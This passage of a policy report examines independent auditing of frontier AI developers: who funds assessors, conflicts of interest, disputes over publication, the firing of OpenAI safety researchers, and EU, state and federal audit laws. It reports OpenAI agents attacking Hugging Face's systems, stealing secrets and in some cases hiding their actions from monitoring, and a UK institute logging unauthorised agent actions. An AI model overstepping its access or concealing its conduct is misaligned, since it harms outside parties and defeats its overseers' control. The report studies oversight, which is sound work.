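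| International organisation | Rival countries may both accept it | Member states can obstruct it |

Private firms have the clearest conflict of interest, but they may be the only ones able to hire enough people. Government institutes vary greatly in resources. The UK's has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while the American one has far less. International work has so far mainly been joint testing by national institutes. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese systems that outsiders had tested before release.

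Industry bodies have worked before, though they look like the weakest choice. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers. It grew into the TÜV system, which now inspects cars and medical devices. The association also insured the boilers, so a lenient inspection could have cost its own members money. An AI industry body that doesn't pay for accidents has no such reason to be strict.

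### Pooled funds and an auditor of auditors

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, run by an independent non-profit organisation, which would choose and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. Even $10 million would buy at least 16 audits at the lowest assurance level.

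This is close to the Gujarat model and would take two of the five powers away from developers, but they would still decide what assessors could see. Contributions would also be voluntary, so a company could leave the fund after a harsh report. Developers could reduce that risk by committing money several years ahead.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including regulators, insurers and business customers such as hospitals. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. However, an insurer has little reason to pay for tests of harms that its policies exclude. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one funding arrangement, since hardly anyone has tested the alternatives. They call for research, and for progress by the end of 2026.

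Changing who pays an auditor does not remove every tie to the companies it audits. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies that signed September's White House accord, and charged them all the same, would get almost 17 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold. They also want auditors to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.

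Accreditation would let customers tell qualified auditors from firms that only claim to be qualified. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades, with separate endorsements for specialities, and a body that could withdraw them. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and refer serious cases for enforcement. Governments would approve its standards, but it could pay its staff more than government salaries. To prevent capture, several governments would appoint its board, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

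The proposed body could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This may be its most useful power, since certification in Gujarat achieved so little without back-checks. Creating such a body could take years. In the meantime, philanthropists and insurers could pay a watchdog to grade published audits, which would require no new law.

### Free credits and changing jobs

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals, some money from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. An earlier policy, which its founder, Beth Barnes, described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, allowed some of these donations but none from senior decision-makers.

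METR uses significant free API credits from developers, both for its own research and for evaluations. The credits in the Hugging Face investigation alone were worth $400,000. METR discloses these credits, and donors could in principle pay for them instead. But donors cannot buy access to an unreleased model, so METR would still depend on developers' cooperation even if it refused every gift.

According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Barnes said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised. It competes for them with developers and a growing commercial sector. Accenture plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year, more than twice the UK institute's budget.

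Some newer work mixes auditing with consulting. In November 2026, OpenAI named the AI research lab Goodfire as one of four independent assessors. Goodfire plans to use its tools to monitor OpenAI's training runs and to "debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). This may make the models safer, but an assessor who has helped repair a model is poorly placed to judge whether the repair worked.

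People also move between developers and evaluators. Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before leaving in 2022 to found the group that became METR. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she said she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations and that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Former employees know where to look for problems, but may bring friendships, grudges or shares they cannot yet sell.

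Moves from evaluators to developers are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim compares outside experts who join AI companies to officials who go to work for the industries they regulated. One of his examples is Dean Ball, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing* who became OpenAI's head of strategic futures in 2026. Hashim notes that Anthropic pays a junior research economist nearly three times a typical professor's salary. His examples are academics and policy experts, so they do not show how often evaluators' own staff join developers.

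Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers, in either direction. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Because so few people have the skills, they would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties. Evaluators should also have to report any job talks with a developer they are assessing, since the conflict begins well before anyone changes jobs.

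### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* cited unnamed people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, though Anthropic seemed to have softened its position by the 8th.

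Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, and that it kept the right to approve reports only by new evaluators. The tiers it announced a week later roughly follow this pattern. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts.

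OpenAI's reply does not rule out a great deal of control, because a company that alone decides what is confidential can remove a finding without rejecting the report. Another of Reuters' sources said the secrets developers most want to protect can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

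Developers reasonably fear leaks, because an evaluator who learns one company's training methods and then works at a rival could pass them on without meaning to. But the two proposed precautions would both weaken scrutiny. The first would have the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators at work, which would discourage other staff from speaking frankly. The second would stop evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. If this ban applied to whole evaluation organisations, each organisation would depend on a single developer, and nobody could repeat METR's comparison of four companies. A ban that applied only to individuals would protect most of the same secrets and weaken scrutiny less.

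More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the evaluators' public letter on minimum conditions. The signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord does not specify how outside evaluation should work.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

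OpenAI says an internal investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company added that the breach went beyond what the three had described in public. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

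Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he was told he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In a published letter, all three said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

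The letter also says that the three coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang told an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not said what the three did, and they themselves may not know everything the company's investigation found. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule and still be punished more harshly for being a critic.

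The dismissals can weaken outside scrutiny whichever account is right. Staff who do not know what they may tell an evaluator will tend to say less. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute, but evaluators who rely on interviews should take it seriously.

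In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Thezvi quotes a letter asking OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Thezvi replies that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that staff need more convincing proof. Written rules would be a start. They should name the subjects employees may discuss with an evaluator without asking permission, and promise written reasons to anyone the company accuses of breaking the rules.

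Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, as OpenAI named METR as an assessor in November, along with Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. But OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, the company will choose which employees Apollo can interview during its four months there, and Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance.

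Every audit needs an agreed scope, and some of these limits may protect genuine secrets. Letting OpenAI choose the interviewees is harder to defend, especially so soon after it dismissed its main contact for outside investigators. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors do. If OpenAI refuses an interview request, Apollo should disclose the refusal in its report and not assume that the interview would have been reassuring.

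## Turning findings into consequences

When a red team shows that a hospital's AI agent leaks patients' records, nothing improves until someone with power over the agent acts. That could be the developer, a customer, an insurer, a court or a regulator, and publicity can push any of them to act.

### Who can act on a finding

The developer can usually act fastest, because nobody else can retrain the model or change its filters. The British and American government institutes have got developers to fix faults before release just by reporting them. Reporting works well when the repair takes little time or money. A developer has less reason to act on a finding that would delay a release, or on one about an internal model that no customer will use.

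Customers can refuse to buy. The hospital can delay its launch, and its contract can require the developer to answer every serious finding within two weeks. A single hospital has little leverage over a large developer, but hospitals that buy as a group have more. An insurer can charge more or exclude a risk. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises investors to ask what an AI company's audits found and whether the company fixed the problems. There is little evidence so far that any of these groups has forced a change to a leading model.

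In court, an audit report can help an injured patient prove that the company knew about a danger. Courts mostly act after the harm, but they can also order a company to stop an activity. Eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked for an order barring further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. However, a company that expects its audit reports to be used against it in court may decide not to commission any.

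Regulators can demand answers and impose fines, but only where a law gives them the power.

### Error rates after a public audit

The best-known evidence that publicity works comes from the face-analysis study that Mökander and colleagues used as an example. Early in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' systems for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies that the first study had not named. Both tests used the same 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The table shows how often each system got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong.

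| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months. But Amazon's system still performed about as badly as the worst systems in that audit, although Amazon could have read the audit and run the same test on its own system. Amazon's and Kairos's systems made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

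The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in the first audit, so they may have been improving too, and the researchers did not choose at random which companies to name. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors used, so some of their improvement might not carry over to other faces. Still, ordinary progress is unlikely to explain a 30-percentage-point improvement in little over a year, given that a company as large as Amazon lagged so far behind.

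Publicity had much less effect on how companies used the technology. Amazon disputed the second audit's methods and kept offering face recognition to the police. It paused police use only in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. Anyone could buy access and repeat the test, the result was a single embarrassing number, and a competitor's better score showed that the fault could be fixed. A finding that a developer's safety team lacks authority has none of these advantages. Outsiders cannot check it, and no competitor publishes a better figure to show that the problem can be fixed.

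### New York City's hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may not use such software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the tool's selection rate for one group by its rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish one far below 0.8 and keep using the tool.

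For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement, a phrase the city defined narrowly. An employer whose managers can overrule the software may conclude that the law does not cover it, and need not tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no tool, has one that falls outside the law, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Employers also have a reason to stay silent. Publishing a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the city's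 fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although they can add up daily.

Enforcement was weak too. The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints, and the state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department had received two of them in two years. Few applicants know that software rejected them, so few can complain. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters went to the wrong place. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it checked, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

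A law on frontier models could avoid most of these mistakes. It could define who it covers using something a regulator can measure, such as computing power or revenue. It could also have a regulator look for violations without waiting for complaints, and require a company to respond to what the auditor finds.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It does not require an outside evaluator.

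The requirement for external scrutiny comes from the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that refuse have to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

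Signatories promise that qualified independent external evaluators will test each covered model as well as their own staff, with two exemptions.

- *The model is similar to a safe one.* A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process or has otherwise qualified as a safe reference. The evidence includes scores on quick benchmarks that are no higher than the earlier model's.
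- *No evaluator is available.* A developer can go ahead if it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risks.

The first exemption is reasonable for small updates, but it depends on the developer's own judgement and on benchmarks that may not measure the relevant danger. The second could become common, since only a few hundred people do this work full-time. A developer that uses either exemption must explain why in its report to the Commission's AI Office.

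The Code also asks signatories to give outside researchers free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against good-faith testing.

The Commission has stronger powers than the Code suggests. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or to the source code. A large developer can't lawfully refuse the Commission, though it can refuse other outside evaluators. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access.

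### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a model, they must also state how much outsiders were involved in assessing it, but they can comply by reporting that none were.

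The law still gives outside findings some force, because a large developer must follow its own framework and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. If an evaluator finds that a company skipped a test it had promised, the finding embarrasses the company and is also evidence of a violation. However, holding companies to their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less in them.

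New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Illinois went further and became the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with its frontier safeguards, starting in 2028.

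California has since regulated AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" AI audits in California. According to Mondaq, an audit is covered if it checks controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for ten years and describe the limits of each audit. According to CalMatters, they also may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff.

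SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organisation (IVO). According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state must designate organisations that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and IVOs must report on their work each year.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the August amendments that made this clear, though it still opposed the bill. SB 813 offers developers help in court. If somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final wording is better, because a weak audit should not shift the burden of proof to the victim. But companies cannot know how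 much an audit will help them until judges have applied that wording.

California's SB 1119 requires companies that run companion chatbots to get independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

In an executive order of 18 September, Newsom brought the register's opening forward to 2027. He also asked state officials for recommendations by 16 November on placing IVOs inside frontier companies, on a government-verified "kill switch" and on wider incident reporting.

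### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, but Goyal and colleagues point out that this did not count, because the law defines such incidents narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk. The definition has four parts:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury. The agents stole passwords and other secrets, but nobody was hurt.
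2. A catastrophic risk comes true. In this law, that means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
4. A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out.

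The fourth part comes closest to applying, because some agents tried to hide what they were doing. The attack happened during an evaluation, though one might argue that OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not deception. The state would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. The law leaves too much room for argument to provide reliable warnings.

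In a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, the Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam said he believed the attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary. His uncertainty is the best argument for a lower reporting threshold. If a rule requires reports only after someone has died, regulators cannot learn from them how often near misses happen.

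### Two federal bills

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would make developers report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

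Anthropic has circulated a competing draft, which Politico obtained in October. The table compares the bill as introduced with that draft. The details of the draft come from Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be examined | Large developers, by a yearly compliance audit; very large ones, also by continuing assessment | Frontier developers and their models, periodically |
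| Who may examine them | For the audit, a competent third party with no financial interest in the developer; for the assessment, an IVO with a federal licence | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department |
| Who hires the examiner | The developer | The developer |
| Warning of an imminent catastrophe | To the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours | To the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
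| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| State rules on frontier audits | Overridden | Overridden |

The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. A very large developer has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion. A regulator can check these figures, so a company, unlike New York's employers, could not quietly decide that the law did not apply to it.

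In the yearly audit, auditors check whether the developer kept to its own framework. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. It must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see the report. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will respond, and the IVO has seven more days to judge whether that response is adequate. A redacted version of the report must appear on the developer's website within 30 days.

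The bill would also fill some gaps in today's voluntary arrangements. Auditors and IVOs could get access to the records, systems and staff they reasonably needed. Officials who thought a redaction too broad could have the government read the full text and rule on it. METR's arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic had no one to settle such disputes. The government could also order a further assessment to check the first, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated pollution readings. A developer that broke the rules could be required to pay up to $1 million a day for each violation.

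The IVO's standard is less convincing. Under it, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO that believed a model would cure several diseases could accept a large chance of disaster, and nobody can reliably estimate either the benefits or the risk. IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That might attract firms that would otherwise fear ruin, but it removes one of the usual penalties for careless work.

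The main remaining penalty for an IVO is losing its licence, which can happen if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this as a market in which licensed verifiers compete and build track records. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. But because catastrophes are rare, a lenient IVO could have a spotless record for years, and developers would have reason to prefer it, as Scholl warned about a similar scheme. The government's repeat assessments would therefore matter more than the market, but the bill permits them without requiring any.

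Anthropic's draft bill does not even require auditors to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls licensing the bare minimum for preventing a race to the bottom among auditors. He also praises parts of the draft, including better rules on auditors' access to information and a requirement that auditors work on a continuing basis.

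The bills differ most on the power to stop a model. Both reserve it for an imminent risk roughly as large as those SB 53 calls catastrophic. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could halt a model's development, release or internal use before having to defend the decision. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

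Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could act. Nathan Calvin, another critic whom thezvi quotes, objects that the department would have to show that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power is open to abuse, but that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also pointed out that the draft lets a court halt internal use and requires developers to report a model that breaks out of its test environment and reaches outside systems.

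Anthropic's fear of abuse has some basis. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February. In June, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. But the June suspension is as much an argument against the draft bill as for it, because the government can already stop some models quickly, without a published standard or an outside evaluator's findings. The FRONTIER Act's written reasons, expiry dates and hearings would give developers more protection than they had in June.

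Neither bill lets officials act long before an emergency. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps early. If an IVO reports that a developer's monitoring system misses half of its agents' misbehaviour, the developer must reply. The IVO must then give its opinion of the reply, which the developer passes on to the government, but nobody can order a repair unless a catastrophe is imminent.

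Both texts are likely to change. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised bill would also leave stronger state laws in force, which would preserve Illinois's audits if they proved stricter. Trahan had not yet released the full text. Cimino said that Anthropic would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators, and that it was considering how to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones.

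Audits under the FRONTIER Act would take time to begin even if the bill passed quickly. If the bill as introduced became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August 2027 and the first compliance audits in March 2028. If the first IVO with room for a client got its licence in February 2028, very large developers would have until February 2029 to hire an IVO.

Democrats won both houses in November's elections and take control in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats may prefer writing a stronger bill to passing this one.

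### The White House accord and the government testers

Until Congress acts, federal policy depends on companies' promises. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused on steps such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord leaves room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. A company that broke the accord would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure, which are weaker and less predictable threats than a fine.

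Government testing is voluntary too. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under agreements with the developers. No law entitles either to see a model before release, and neither can block its release. Still, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, versions the public never sees, early safeguards, and internal information about security. Anthropic changed its defences because of what the researchers found.

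A developer can also refuse to allow testing before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release. The report relied on people familiar with the matter, who said the decision had caused concern in the British government. A government spokesperson said only that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

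Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations because of its hacking and biology capabilities, which might explain the refusal. But the earlier Mythos 5 was restricted in a similar way, and the institute tested that one. A few weeks before the new release, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents in its own tests, 17 of them by agents running Mythos 5. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid another accident or embarrassing report, or may have been following American restrictions. The public can't tell which, and Anthropic had no legal duty to explain.

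### Should the law require audits?

The refusal over Mythos 5.1 is a strong argument for a mandate, because it concerned one of the most capable models in the world and a tester that had just found serious problems with the previous version. Developers are most likely to refuse voluntary access when they have the most to lose from it. A mandate would also apply to careless companies, which are the least likely to volunteer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

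Developers often object that giving outsiders access would endanger their secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, said in a New York Times article about the Hugging Face attack that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. The comparison is fair for commercial secrets, but a model's weights are easier to copy than a reactor.

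Some opponents accept audits but object to each state setting its own rules. BSA argued that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both California bills and also wants a mandatory national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, which the group assumes would follow. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is almost no guide to the cost of auditing a few frontier developers. Duplicate audits would be wasteful, but SB 813 already directs the state to let companies reuse suitable audits done for other purposes.

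The more serious objection is that an audit law may achieve very little. New York City's law produced no visible audit at most of the employers that Wright and colleagues examined. If Congress required deep audits next year, there would also be too few auditors to do them. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this shortage by setting separate deadlines for compliance audits and IVO assessments, and by requiring a yearly government report on whether there are enough IVOs.

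A mandate is still worth having if lawmakers start with what auditors can already do. Lawmakers could soon require yearly compliance audits of the largest developers, and leave the harder judgement of whether safeguards are adequate until there are licensed assessors. Without any new auditors, they could also require developers to report every loss of control, including those that hurt nobody, and to explain publicly whenever they refuse a government institute's request to test a model.
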